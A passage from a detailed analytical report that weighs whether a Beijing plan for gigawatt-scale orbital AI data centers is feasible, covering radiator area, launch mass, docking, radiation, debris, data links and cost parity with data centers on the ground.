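By contrast, an article in Space War bases its comparison on the International Space Station, whose main radiators shed 70 kilowatts through 422 square meters. At that rate of 166 watts per square meter, a gigawatt would require 6 square kilometers. The comparison shows that real radiators fall well short of ideal ones, but it is too pessimistic about data centers. The station's ammonia runs at about 3 degrees Celsius because it has to cool a cabin for people. At 77 degrees, the same panels would shed at least two and a half times as much heat, reducing the area to about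 2.3 square kilometers.

Mugdho and colleagues simulated an Nvidia A100, a 400-watt GPU from 2020, with a radiator that could shed only 200 watts. The chip's clock speed had to fall by more than half, mostly because the radiator was so small. They assumed it would shed 100 watts per square meter, about an eighth of the Stefan-Boltzmann limit for one face at 85 degrees. More usefully, they found that the GPU's core overheated even when the radiator could remove all the heat, because so much of the heat came from one small area. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) makes the same point about whole satellites, which can have a safe average temperature and still contain a chip that is too hot. It adds that a processor's peak speed is a poor measure of capacity if the satellite can't remove the heat continuously.

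NSDPI's report says in its discussion of uses that sunlight and the vacuum of space remove the power and cooling constraints that data centers face on the ground. Its technical section, however, attributes over a third of an orbital data center's operating costs to shedding heat and predicts that operators will need new kinds of folding radiator.

The estimates imply very different panel areas for a single server rack. *AsterMind V1* (2026) cites a calculation that 4 square meters of panel at 45°C can shed 4 kilowatts if both sides face deep space. At that rate, a 140-kilowatt rack would need 140 square meters. At the space station's rate, it would need about 840. The table scales the estimates to a gigawatt of heat.

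| Estimate | Conditions | Panel area for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* | 97°C, both faces, nothing absorbed | 0.5 km² |
| *AsterMind V1* | 45°C, both faces, nothing absorbed | 1.0 km² |
| Turyshev | 77°C, both faces, absorbed heat included | 1.0 km² |
| Zhang's figure for Chenguang-1 | Temperature not stated | 2.0 km² |
| *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* | About 35°C, one face | 2.9 km² |
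| *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* | Electronics at about 80°C | 3.0 km² |
| Space War | Space station's rate | 6.0 km² |
| Mugdho and colleagues | 85°C, deliberately cautious | 10 km² |

The most believable range for a gigawatt center's radiator area is one to three square kilometers. The International Space Station can shed about 126 kilowatts of heat, including heat from its solar power equipment, through roughly 645 square meters of radiator panels. A gigawatt center would have to shed nearly 8,000 times as much.

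The GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, says the basic power and cooling components are mature, but nobody has shown that they can support a data center. It considers small centers that process data from space closer to working than large ones that train AI models. It says that the large centers would need bigger solar arrays than any launched and assembled in space by April 2026, and that cooling at that scale is unproven.

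### The conflict between cooling and short cables

Cooling is a particular problem for the Beijing plan because it calls for centralized data centers. If the builders pack a million cards close together, the cables between them can be short, but the heat has to travel hundreds of meters to reach the outer parts of the radiator. Moving it that far would almost certainly require pumped coolant loops on a scale nobody has tried in orbit.

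The builders could instead put the chips on the backs of the solar panels. A gigawatt center needs at least 2.5 square kilometers of array, and the back of the array could shed the servers' heat at close to room temperature. In the integrated-panel design, each kilowatt of computing has its own 2.9 square meters of solar cells and radiator, so heat travels little more than a meter at most. But a million of those panels would cover 2.9 square kilometers. Even in the most compact layout, cards at opposite ends would be more than a kilometer apart, so the center would lose much of the advantage of being in one place.

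## Launching, assembling and maintaining the system

A gigawatt center would probably weigh between 34,000 and 75,000 tonnes. China put about 280 tonnes of spacecraft into orbit in 2025, so launch is the weakest part of Zhang's case for finishing the center by 2035. Nobody has shown that assembly or repair works at this scale. Laser links look good enough for answering users' questions in text, but much too slow for ordinary training of one large model across separate satellites.

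### How much a gigawatt would weigh

Chenguang-1 weighs about 400 kilograms for 6 kilowatts of power, or about 67 kilograms per kilowatt. At that ratio, a one-gigawatt system would weigh about 67,000 tonnes, or 160 times as much as the International Space Station. All the satellites, spent rockets and debris now in orbit together weigh roughly 15,000 tonnes.

The table compares this with other estimates, with launches spread evenly over 2031 to 2035. Ten tonnes is a reasonable load for a partly reusable medium rocket, and 100 tonnes for a giant one. Both are below the rockets' advertised maximums because a dawn-dusk orbit is fairly high and rockets launched into it gain no useful speed from the Earth's rotation.

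| Basis | kg per kW | Mass of 1 GW | Launches a year, 10 t each | Launches a year, 100 t each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk's figure | 10 | 10,000 t | 200 | 20 |
| Starlink V2 Mini | 27 | 27,000 t | 540 | 54 |
| Turyshev, no repairs | 34–59 | 34,000–59,000 t | 680–1,180 | 68–118 |
| Turyshev, with robots, spares and reserve satellites | 50–75 | 50,000–75,000 t | 1,000–1,500 | 100–150 |
| Chenguang-1 | 67 | 67,000 t | 1,330 | 133 |

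A small test satellite usually weighs more per kilowatt than a large system would. Turyshev's base case allows 29.4 kilograms per kilowatt for power and cooling equipment. At that rate, Chenguang-1 would carry about 176 kilograms of it, leaving 224 kilograms, or 37 per kilowatt, for the structure, flight computers, thrusters, radios, camera and server. Some of these parts would weigh little more on a much larger satellite. Turyshev estimates that all of them together would come to 7 to 40 kilograms per kilowatt on a 100-kilowatt satellite, so the saving could be large or almost nothing.

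There is also an error in the other direction, because Chenguang-1's 6 kilowatts is the whole satellite's peak power, while Turyshev counts only power that reaches the servers continuously. If Chenguang-1's server gets 80% of the 6 kilowatts, the satellite's specific mass is 83 kilograms per kilowatt.

The lowest figure is 10,000 tonnes per gigawatt, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt, which *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* bases on a claim by Musk. NSDPI has the same ratio in its optimistic scenario, but gives 27 kilograms per kilowatt (37 watts per kilogram) for the Starlink V2 Mini, a communications relay that doesn't have to power and cool a data center around the clock. In its slow scenario, Forethought expects about 1,095 Starship launches to carry 4 gigawatts, which implies about 41 kilograms per kilowatt. This is within Turyshev's range.

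*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* proposes reducing mass by combining solar cells, computing hardware and radiators in single panels, which need no pumps or separate radiators. Thousands of these panels would form a 16-megawatt satellite, and 63 such satellites would supply a gigawatt. The idea is sensible, but the low mass is a design goal until someone flies a large panel of this kind.

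### China's launch capacity

Kinetica-1, the rocket that launched Chenguang-1, is suitable only for the plan's first stage. It carried just over 16 tonnes in its first fifteen flights, or about 1.1 tonnes per flight. Its maker, CAS Space, is now moving to monthly launches, according to Yicai. At that rate, the rocket would lift about 13 tonnes a year. If it carried only satellites like Chenguang-1, they would total about 200 kilowatts.

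China launched about 200 tonnes of spacecraft on 64 rockets in 2022. It made about 90 launches in 2025, which would come to about 280 tonnes at the same average load. This estimate may be high, because the 2022 total included two large space station modules. A 50,000-tonne center would require launching 10,000 tonnes a year, about 36 times the 2025 estimate. The institute can't simply buy the extra launches abroad, because US export rules effectively keep Chinese satellites off American rockets.

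Reusable rockets are the obvious way to close the gap, and China made progress on them in 2026. On July 10, a ship caught Long March 10B's first stage in a net after the rocket's maiden flight, according to Bela's *China recovers reusable rocket used in the maiden launch* (2026). On August 19, the private company LandSpace landed the first stage of its Zhuque-3 on land after the rocket sent a satellite toward orbit, according to Xinhua's *China launches Zhuque-3, achieving its first rocket recovery on land* (2026). At least five more Chinese rockets could soon follow, including CAS Space's Kinetica-2, according to *China recovered its first reusable rocket and showed a new way* (2026).

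But after landing a stage, the operator still has to refly it many times, quickly and cheaply. It also has to build a new upper stage for every flight, because Long March 10B's second stage is expendable, as Williams (2026) explains in *China Successfully Tests Reusable Long March-10B*. SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 stage in December 2015 and took ten years to reach 165 launches a year. If China matched that pace, it would reach the same rate in 2036. At 10 tonnes per launch, that would be 1,650 tonnes a year.

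Falcon's fastest growth came between 2020 and 2025, when launches rose from about 25 a year to 165, doubling roughly every two years. If China's yearly mass to orbit also doubled every two years, starting from 280 tonnes in 2025, it would reach 2,240 tonnes in 2031 and 8,960 tonnes in 2035. Even with such rapid growth, the total from 2031 through 2035 would be about 25,000 tonnes, only half of what a 50,000-tonne center needs.

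The center would also have to compete for that capacity. China is building two internet constellations, the state-owned Guowang, with about 13,000 planned satellites, and Shanghai's Thousand Sails, with about 15,000. At half a tonne each, the satellites would weigh 14,000 tonnes in total. To keep its radio frequencies under international rules, Guowang must have about half its satellites in orbit by 2032 and all of them by 2034. The government is unlikely to give up those frequencies to make room for a data center. If most of both constellations go up after 2030, about 11,000 tonnes of capacity would remain, enough for a gigawatt only at Musk's figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt.

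Long March 9, a planned rocket the size of Starship, could change this calculation. It is designed to carry 150 tonnes to low orbit, and Forethought expects it to first fly between 2030 and 2033. If it could take 100 tonnes to a dawn-dusk orbit, 500 flights would carry a 50,000-tonne center. To meet the 2035 goal, it would have to go from its first flight to more than a hundred a year almost immediately. Starship made only 11 flights in its first three years or so, all of them tests.

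### Docking thousands of modules

If a 5-tonne satellite supplies 100 kilowatts, a one-gigawatt center needs 10,000 of them. To join them all between 2031 and 2035, the builders would have to make five or six dockings a day, whereas China's Tiangong space station receives three or four spacecraft a year.

Each arriving satellite has to match the center's orbit, approach at a few centimeters a second, and latch on without pushing the structure out of position. If the modules share only data, the joint needs little more than latches and a cable. Sharing electricity requires heavy connectors that robots can safely plug in, and sharing coolant requires fluid couplings that hardly leak. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, a later study by Turyshev, limits leakage from each coolant loop to about 0.3 kilograms a year.

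Crews and robots have already assembled space stations in orbit. The International Space Station weighs about 420 tonnes and is 109 meters long. Its main construction took 13 years, more than 40 launches and well over a hundred spacewalks. China assembled Tiangong from three modules of more than 20 tonnes each in 2021 and 2022, and its cargo ships dock automatically. A gigawatt center would be more than ten times as long as the International Space Station and over a hundred times as heavy, and it would have no crew to fix problems such as a stuck latch.

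Turyshev's study rates each technology's readiness from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (proven in flight). Rendezvous and docking score 7 to 9. A large radiator that robots can isolate and replace scores 3 to 5. A complete one-megawatt center that robots can maintain scores 2 to 4, even though most of its parts have flown in some form.

Larger structures are also more flexible. If a simple beam's stiffness and mass per meter stay the same, the frequency of its slowest vibration is proportional to 1/L², where L is its length. If a 100-meter truss sways once every 10 seconds, a one-kilometer truss of the same build sways once every 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Every docking and thruster firing could start a slow swing that the control system must damp without making it worse. Engineers can use deeper trusses, spread small thrusters across the structure, and give the robots local frames to push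 against, but all of these add mass.

The study's own gigawatt system has 10,000 units of 100 kilowatts each, perhaps grouped into platforms of 1 to 10 megawatts, with several separate service depots. Turyshev warns against designing a gigawatt system so that a single fault could disable all of it, or concentrating it in one orbital plane. The Beijing plan's docked centers come close to doing both.

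The institute might keep most of the benefit of docking by building 100 platforms of 10 megawatts each and flying them separately. Each platform could hold about 10,000 one-kilowatt cards connected by short cables, enough to train a substantial model. Each would still need 100 modules, but a failed docking would delay only 1% of the system.

### Managing the power

Orbital Chenguang's research agreement with the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus covers energy management. On a single satellite, energy-management software charges the batteries before an eclipse and cuts power to a server that overheats. Once satellites dock, the software must also control which modules supply power to others and disconnect a short circuit before it disrupts neighboring modules. Carrying 10 megawatts across a joint at Chenguang-1's 270 volts would take 37,000 amperes. Raising the voltage to 10,000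 volts would reduce the current to 1,000 amperes, but exposed conductors at such high voltages can arc in the thin plasma of low orbit, so they need reliable insulation.

If each module powers itself, as Zhang's idea of a standard module suggests, the designers could avoid much of this. But a module with a weak array couldn't draw power from the next, so each would need its own safety margin.

### Failed cards and robot repairs

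If nobody can replace failed hardware, a center loses capacity over time. Forethought assumes 9% of computing capacity fails each year from chip failures, radiation and mechanical faults. At that rate, a center that started with a million cards would have about 620,000 working after five years. Forethought estimates an operator would need about 38% more solar arrays, radiators and other supporting hardware over that period to make up for the losses.

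An operator could partly offset card failures by launching spare cards and switching them on as others fail. In Turyshev's servicing study, a replaceable 5-kilowatt server module weighs 20 to 35 kilograms, or 4 to 7 kilograms per kilowatt, a small part of the satellite's mass. Installing 60% more cards than the satellite can power at once would add 2 to 4 kilograms per kilowatt. But the cards are the most expensive part of the center, and the spares would grow obsolete before they were used.

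Turyshev prefers robots for maintenance and expects each megawatt to need about 400 repair and replacement jobs a year, most of them planned upgrades. A gigawatt center would therefore need more than 1,000 jobs a day and a fleet of 250 to 350 robots. Even if only one job in a thousand needed outside help, the center would need that help about 400 times a year. Turyshev thinks resident human technicians could become worth their cost at this size, under favorable assumptions.

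Robots would reduce the mass the operator must launch for upgrades. Replacing whole satellites every four years would require launching 12,500 tonnes a year for a one-gigawatt center, while replacing only the server modules would require 1,250 tonnes a year. Including repairs, batteries, packaging and other supplies, the study's estimate is 5,300 to 9,000 tonnes a year. That would require at least 530 ten-tonne launches a year after the center is finished.

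### Radiation

Fast particles can flip a bit in memory, crash a processor, or create a short circuit that destroys a chip unless the power is cut quickly. They also cause damage that builds up over the years. Error-correcting memory fixes many flipped bits, and watchdog circuits restart a processor that stops responding.

Commercial AI chips seem to tolerate the gradual damage fairly well. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested one of Google's chips in a proton beam. Its memory began to show irregularities at nearly three times the dose they expected over five years in orbit, and the chip survived about twenty times the expected five-year dose. But their satellites would fly at 650 kilometers, and the dose is somewhat higher at 750.

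Sudden errors are a bigger problem for training than for answering questions. A chatbot's operator can send a failed request to another card, but in ordinary training, one failed card can stop every card working on the same model until the software restores a saved copy. If radiation interrupted each card only once a year, a center with a million cards would have an interruption every 32 seconds. Operators on the ground handle frequent failures by saving progress often and keeping spare servers ready, but a larger and less reliable cluster still spends more of its time recovering.

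### Debris and disposal

The planned orbit passes through one of the most crowded regions of space. Fragments remain there from China's 2007 anti-satellite missile test at an altitude of about 860 kilometers and from a 2009 collision between two satellites at about 790 kilometers. The air at these heights is so thin that debris can stay in orbit for decades or centuries.

For a rough estimate of the collision risk, we can assume that 2,000 tracked objects are spread evenly through the layer between 700 and 800 kilometers, and that they cross the plane of the center's solar array at an average of 5 kilometers a second. About 25 of them would hit a center with an area of 5 square kilometers each year if it never moved out of their way. Pieces between one and ten centimeters across are more than twenty times as numerous, and most are too small to track. On average, more than one of these would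 hit the center each day.

The center can avoid tracked objects with little fuel. A change in speed of about one centimeter a second, made a day ahead, moves it 2 kilometers along its orbit. But predictions of debris positions are uncertain, so the operator would have to dodge many objects that would have missed the center anyway. Each maneuver would also have to move the whole flexible structure without setting it swinging.

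The system needs to be designed to withstand hits from small debris. A centimeter-sized fragment would pierce a thin solar panel and disable a few cells, but one that hit a coolant loop could drain it. Turyshev proposes dividing the radiators into many sections, with valves that isolate a leak. Better tracking would also help, and China's first commercial debris-monitoring satellite, which launched on the same rocket as Chenguang-1, is meant to help catalog small fragments.

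Splitting the center into separate satellites would limit the damage from each hit, but it wouldn't reduce the total number of hits, because the total area would stay the same. Losing a 100-kilowatt satellite would remove 0.01% of a gigawatt center's capacity. If a large object tore through a docked center, it could break the center into pieces that would threaten everything else in that orbit.

The center has to come down at the end of its life. Lowering one side of the orbit from 750 kilometers into the atmosphere takes a change in speed of about 200 meters a second. For a 50,000-tonne center, that requires roughly 3,200 tonnes of chemical propellant. Electric thrusters could bring it down gradually with less than 1,000 tonnes. The operator would probably have to undock the modules and remove them a few at a time, so each would need a tug to collect it or a thruster that still works after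 ten years or more.

### Links between satellites

Several Chinese experts say networking is one of the problems in space computing that still has no satisfactory solution, according to *人工智能与太空算力双向奔赴* (China Securities Journal, 中国证券报, 2026). Jiguang Xingtong achieved a laser link of 400 gigabits per second between two satellites, which is fast for space. In a typical cluster of Nvidia H100 chips on the ground, however, each chip has its own 400-gigabit connection to the network between servers, and the links between chips inside a server are much faster. A satellite with Chenguang-1's eight cards would need eight such laser links to match the network between servers, and one with 100 cards would need 100.

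A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 16 terabits, so sending a full copy over one 400-gigabit-per-second link takes 40 seconds. Ordinary training exchanges a comparable amount of data at every step, while the computation in each step may take only a few seconds. Forethought expects limits like this to confine orbital data centers to inference at first.

Engineers could change the training method instead of docking the satellites. With Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, for example, groups of chips train separately and combine their results only every few hundred steps. If satellites exchanged updates once an hour, a 40-second delay would hardly matter. Such methods have worked on smaller models, but each group still needs enough memory and fast enough internal connections to train its own copy of the model.

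### Links to the ground

A laser's peak rate is a poor guide to how much data it can deliver in a day. Huxiu reports that new software alone raised AIRSAT-02's rate from 60 to 120 gigabits per second, and that its longest session sent 12.66 terabits. But a satellite at 750 kilometers might be in view of one ground station for only about 50 minutes a day. If clouds block half of that time, a 120-gigabit-per-second link averages about 2 gigabits per second over the whole day.

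The plan's relay satellites could fix the visibility problem by passing data to whichever station has clear sky. If five stations each have clear sky half the time and their weather is unrelated, at least one is usable 97% of the time. But clouds often cover whole regions, and a moderate correlation of 0.3 between sites lowers this to about 79%, according to Turyshev's formula. To offer a dependable service, the operator would need stations spread across a large area, or radio links as a backup.

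Whether these links are fast enough depends on how much data a job moves per unit of energy. A million cards that together produced 32 gigabits of text per second would send down only about 14 megabytes per kilowatt-hour. At 9 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour, a value Turyshev uses as an example, a gigawatt center would need 20 terabits per second, or about 170 lasers as fast as AIRSAT-02's, all working continuously.

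Training can work with slow links to the ground because the data has to go up only once. Fifteen trillion tokens of text take up about 60 terabytes. If a laser could send data up as fast as AIRSAT-02 sends it down, uploading the text would take 38 sessions as long as that satellite's longest. Ten petabytes of video would take more than 6,000, so an operator might do better to load the video into the satellites' storage before launch.

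## Whether computing in orbit can match the cost on the ground

The Beijing plan is very unlikely to meet its goal of bringing the cost of computing in orbit close to the cost on the ground between 2028 and 2030. At 2026 prices, most estimates put the satellites and launches for one gigawatt at roughly $50 billion to $100 billion, while a ground operator spends about $9 billion over five years on everything except the computing hardware. Free solar power narrows that gap only slightly, because electricity is only about 7% of the cost of an AI data center.

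Cost parity means that the same computation costs as much in orbit as on the ground, counting everything the operator pays for over the hardware's life: chips, buildings or satellites, launches, repairs and interest. Zhang Shancong's argument covers only some of these costs, namely power, land and cooling. The plan aims to "approach" parity, in Seibo's wording, which might allow a premium of 20% but surely not 200%.

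### What a gigawatt costs on the ground

A gigawatt of servers typically costs $44 billion to build, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. About $30 billion goes to chips and other computing hardware, and $14 billion to the building, land, and electrical and cooling equipment. Operators usually replace the hardware after about five years, but the building can house several generations of it. Estimates of the hardware's price vary widely, and *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* gives only $12 billion to $20 billion. The difference has less effect on the comparison with orbit because the same chips would be used there.

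Epoch AI has also modeled the yearly cost of a typical American center, including a return on the money invested, and arrives at $8.5 billion per gigawatt. The model's inputs show how much of that is electricity. The servers run at 71% of capacity on average, cooling and other equipment add 14%, and power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million a year

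That is 7% of the total. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), a study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, finds a similar result using a different method. It estimates that owning and running one Nvidia B300 GPU on the ground costs $2.37 an hour, of which $0.21 covers all operating costs, mostly electricity.

An orbital operator also saves the cost of the building, which adds $0.36 an hour. Together, the building and operating costs are 24% of the total. Orbit is cheaper only if satellites, launches and everything else it requires cost less than that 24%.

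### How scarce power and land are in China

Zhang's first premise is that data centers on the ground are running out of power, land and cooling. The claim about power is much truer of the United States than of China. Connecting a data center to the grid in northern Virginia takes about seven years, and Nishball and colleagues expect the main American grids to go from having spare capacity to being about 40 gigawatts short by 2030.

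American companies are avoiding the queue for grid connections by generating their own power on site, at 11 to 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 17 cents, the electricity bill in Epoch AI's model doubles, but the total cost rises by only about 7%. Delay is more expensive. Nishball and colleagues value getting 200 megawatts running six months early at $400 million to $500 million, so an American company might pay extra for orbit if it could get satellites sooner than a grid connection. But Nishball and colleagues expect chip production to be the tighter limit for the next few years, and moving to orbit would not increase the supply of chips.

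Industrial electricity costs about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 9 cents in the United States. Building a data center costs about $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States. These figures come from ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, which identifies chips as China's main constraint and electricity as America's. It reports that many Chinese data centers sit idle because they lack advanced chips or customers. China's data centers used about 2% of the country's electricity in 2025.

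Land and cooling are minor costs too. China Telecom's data center park in Inner Mongolia covers about one square kilometer, less than half the area of the solar cells that a gigawatt in orbit would need. ChinaTalk estimates that water for a modern 400-megawatt center in China would cost about $20,000 over three years. Power and land are harder to find in Beijing, but a company can build in Inner Mongolia instead.

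The chip shortage makes orbit less attractive for China. By ChinaTalk's figures, a data center using Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems does about half as much computing as one using Nvidia's GB200 racks with the same power. An operator on the ground can make up for this with more cheap electricity, but doubling the power in orbit means building and launching twice as many satellites.

### The launch price at which costs meet

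A simple model gives a rough idea of how cheap launches would have to be. It compares one gigawatt in each place over five years, with these assumptions:

- Both centers use the same chips, which cost $30 billion and last five years.
- The ground facility costs $14 billion and lasts 15 years, so a third of its price belongs to this generation of chips. Running it costs $0.9 billion a year, the figure in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*. Everything except the chips then comes to $9.2 billion.
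- The satellites last five years, and their chips burn up with them.
- Ground stations and satellite control cost $1 billion over the five years. This is generous to orbit, since Nishball and colleagues' estimate for the mid-2030s works out at about $3.4 billion.
- Each year 9% of the capacity in orbit fails, as Forethought assumes, and nobody repairs it. The average over five years is then about 80% of the starting capacity, so the operator launches 25% more satellites to deliver the same computation.
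- The extra satellites' chips add nothing to the bill, because a ground operator also has to replace failed chips.
- Both operators pay the same interest, which the model leaves out.

The operator can then spend (9.2 − 1) ÷ 1.25 ≈ $6.5 billion on building and launching each gigawatt of satellites. The launch price at parity is whatever remains after building them, divided by their mass:

launch price per kg = ($6.5 billion − cost of building the satellites) ÷ total mass in kg

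The table shows the result for three masses: Elon Musk's figure, the Starlink V2 Mini's, and a mid-range estimate for a gigawatt center. At one dollar per watt, satellites would cost a billion dollars per gigawatt.

| Cost of the satellite, without chips | 10 kg per kW | 27 kg per kW | 50 kg per kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 per watt | $350/kg | $130/kg | $70/kg |
| $5 per watt | $150/kg | $57/kg | $31/kg |
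| $10 per watt | No parity | No parity | No parity |

At the most realistic mass, computing in orbit would match the cost on the ground only if launches cost about $30 to $70 per kilogram and satellites cost $3 to $5 per watt. Satellites cost far more than that now. NSDPI uses $22 per watt for satellite hardware, and the 2026 design in *To Boldly Go* works out at about $49. At either price, computing in orbit would cost more than on the ground even if launches were free.

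Nishball and colleagues put a Falcon 9 launch at $1,400 to $1,800 per kilogram, while Turyshev's benchmark, based on SpaceX's public price for a whole rocket, is about $3,400. Orbital Chenguang will have to use Chinese rockets. LandSpace's goal for its reusable Zhuque-3 is about 20,000 yuan ($2,900) per kilogram, still more than 40 times too expensive.

Several of the model's assumptions favor orbit. If the operator has to pay for the extra chips, they cost $7.5 billion, leaving only about $500 million for the satellites and launches. Chips worth $30 billion also lose about $500 million in value every month over a five-year life, even when idle. For a gigawatt, an eight-month launch delay like Chenguang-1's would therefore waste $4 billion.

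Investors may also want a higher return from a riskier project. Nishball and colleagues assume a return of 15% a year for orbit at first and 10.3% for the ground. The higher return raises the cost of nearly identical computing hardware from $1.81 to $2.00 per GPU-hour, a difference almost as large as the ground center's entire operating cost.

Parity is even harder to reach in China, because ground data centers cost less to build and power there. If we reduce the ground center's construction cost by 40% and its electricity bill by a third, in line with ChinaTalk's comparison, its total cost excluding chips falls from $9.2 billion to about $6 billion. Satellites at $5 per watt then couldn't reach parity at any launch price. Satellites at $3 per watt and 50 kilograms per kilowatt would need a launch price of about $20 per kilogram. Forethought estimates a practical minimum of $13 per kilogram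 for Starship, mostly for propellant and ground operations.

### Why published estimates disagree

Brendan Lynch, an analyst at Barclays, estimates that computing in orbit costs about three times as much as on the ground. Awesome Capital's *SpaceX IPO Lifts Off As Data Center Race Moves From Ashburn* (2026) gives his figures for building and operating over five years as $51 billion per gigawatt in orbit and $16 billion on the ground. The $16 billion can't include the chips, which alone cost about $30 billion. If we add that to both figures, orbit costs about 1.8 times as much.

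NSDPI also leaves out the chips and gets $135.6 billion for orbit against $16.6 billion for the ground. It used an online calculator by the space engineer Andrew McCalip. With McCalip's own settings, the calculator gave $42.4 billion for orbit, according to Space4Peace's *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal*. One reason for the difference is that NSDPI assumes sunlight for only 60% of each orbit, which is right for an ordinary low orbit but not for a dawn-dusk one. With sunlight 97% of the time, its total would fall to about $84 billion if costs are proportional to the size of the satellites' power systems.

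Nishball and colleagues include the cost of the chips and still find a large gap, $8.64 per GPU-hour in orbit against $2.37 on the ground. After they allow for spare GPUs and interruptions from radiation, orbit costs $10.91, 4.4 times as much as the $2.49 on the ground. They priced a small satellite with 16 GPUs at 2026 costs, so mass production would close part of the gap. They think orbit could cost only about 30% more by the early 2030s. They expect parity around 2040, provided that launches, radiators and solar arrays become much cheaper and engineers solve the problems of radiation and failing GPUs.

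Two other estimates of current costs are similar to theirs. The consulting firm Wood Mackenzie estimates that a gigawatt in orbit costs $170 billion, including about $100 billion for launches and satellites, according to a passage reposted on the forum thread *Data Centers In Space Space space*. According to SatNews (2026), the bank BNP Paribas estimates a cost of more than $100 billion in orbit, compared with about $50 billion on the ground, and thinks orbit becomes viable when launches cost less than about $300 per kilogram. Bain & Company's estimate is much lower, with a premium of about 50% for a 100-megawatt constellation today.

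The table leaves the chips out of every estimate, so that it shows only the costs that differ between orbit and the ground.

| Estimate | Launch price per kg | Orbit, per GW | Ground, per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSDPI | $1,600 | $136 billion | $17 billion |
| Nishball and colleagues (construction and launch only) | About $1,600 | $102 billion | $13 billion |
| Barclays | About $1,500 | $51 billion | $16 billion |
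| Forethought, conservative | $250 | $23 billion | $12 billion |
| Forethought, median | $100 | $9 billion | $12 billion |
| Forethought, optimistic | $50 | $5 billion | $12 billion |

The ground estimates are close together, while the orbital ones differ by a factor of nearly 30. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the cost of putting a watt of working power in orbit. Launch is the largest part of that cost today. At 50 kilograms per kilowatt, launching costs $80 per watt at $1,600 per kilogram, but only $5 at $100 per kilogram. After the launch price, the price of the satellite matters most. With an assumed launch price of $1 per kilogram, NSDPI's total was still $58.9 billion.

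In Forethought's median scenario, computing in orbit is cheaper than on the ground because satellites and launches together cost no more than about $9 per watt, less than half of what NSDPI assumes for the satellite hardware alone. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* puts the cost of launching a gigawatt at just $2 billion and calls the prospects for answering users' questions in orbit promising, but it doesn't estimate the cost of the satellites.

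Turyshev's model includes both costs. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, he finds that building and launching a satellite can cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram in total. That limit is looser than the simple model's because he compares the satellite with the full price of a ground facility, which lasts much longer, and doesn't count failures and operations until a later step. When he adds them, a 10% annual chance of losing each satellite raises the cost of computing delivered over five years by 27%.

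BCG, a consulting firm, estimates that over 20 years of ownership, computing in orbit today costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as computing on the ground. It expects the ratio to fall to about 1.5 within a decade, or to 1.1 to 1.2 if Starship is as cheap as SpaceX hopes and few satellites fail. In BCG's realistic scenario, the ratio is 1.8 if 30% of satellites fail and 1.5 if 10% do.

### The best case for parity

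Google's Project Suncatcher compares the cost of launching a satellite with the cost of electricity for a data center on the ground. NSDPI cites the project's range for American data centers, $570 to $3,000 a year per kilowatt (NSDPI writes "per kWh", evidently by mistake). Google thinks launches would have to cost less than $200 per kilogram by 2035. At $200, launching a satellite like the Starlink V2 Mini would cost $5,400 per kilowatt, or $1,080 a year over five years, which is within that range.

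This is a good argument that launch costs needn't rule out orbital computing forever. But it leaves out the cost of building the satellite, which at $5 per watt would add $1,000 a year for each kilowatt. And the electricity bill in Epoch AI's model is about $590, near the bottom of Google's range.

SpaceX has a stronger case because it builds rockets and satellites, so it pays the cost of a launch rather than the price a customer would be charged. Forethought estimates that if both stages of Starship flew ten times each, launches would cost SpaceX about $93 per kilogram, and 25 flights each would reduce that to about $51. In the median scenario, a gigawatt in orbit costs $35.0 billion over five years, including chips, compared with $37.6 billion on the ground. Musk said in late 2025 that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. SpaceX is more cautious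 in the filing for its stock market listing, where it warns that the timeline for large-scale deployment "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

Little of this helps Orbital Chenguang directly, because it can't use Starship. Its best hope is probably cheap manufacturing. China makes most of the world's solar panels, and its factories have cut the price of many products by mass-producing them. If they did the same for satellites, $3 to $5 per watt might become realistic, though probably not by 2030.

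Repairs could also help. If the satellites lasted ten years and robots replaced the chips after five, the cost of one set of satellites would be spread over two generations of chips. At $5 per watt and 50 kilograms per kilowatt, the launch price at which computing in orbit matches the cost on the ground would rise from $31 to about $160 per kilogram, not counting the cost of the robots and spare parts. A large docked center may be easier for robots to service than thousands of separate satellites, which could give the Beijing design an economic advantage. But under the plan, development of in-orbit assembly starts in earnest only in 2028, too late to affect costs by 2030.

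### Computing that can cost more

Computing in orbit doesn't have to match the cost on the ground when it processes data that satellites collect. Turyshev separates this work from general computing for people on the ground, which does have to compete directly with ordinary data centers. By Nishball and colleagues' figures, an hour of GPU time costs about $6 more in orbit, a trivial sum if using it there reveals a forest fire several hours earlier. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026), which drew on a study funded by the European Space Agency, likewise finds orbital data centers uncompetitive for general use but promising for Earth observation.

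BCG expects a much larger market, with orbital data centers taking 10% to 15% of the global AI data center business by 2040. That market includes processing government data that must stay out of foreign networks, and jobs that can wait, such as translating documents in bulk or generating video. Both are doubtful reasons to pay more for computing in orbit, because a ground data center inside the country can also keep data out of foreign networks, and customers who don't mind waiting can choose the cheapest supplier.

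There is a real market for processing data from space, but it requires little power. If a thousand observation satellites each needed one kilowatt of computing, the total would be one megawatt. That is five times the Beijing plan's target for 2027 but only a thousandth of its target for 2035.

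## What the $8.4 billion is and how it could be spent

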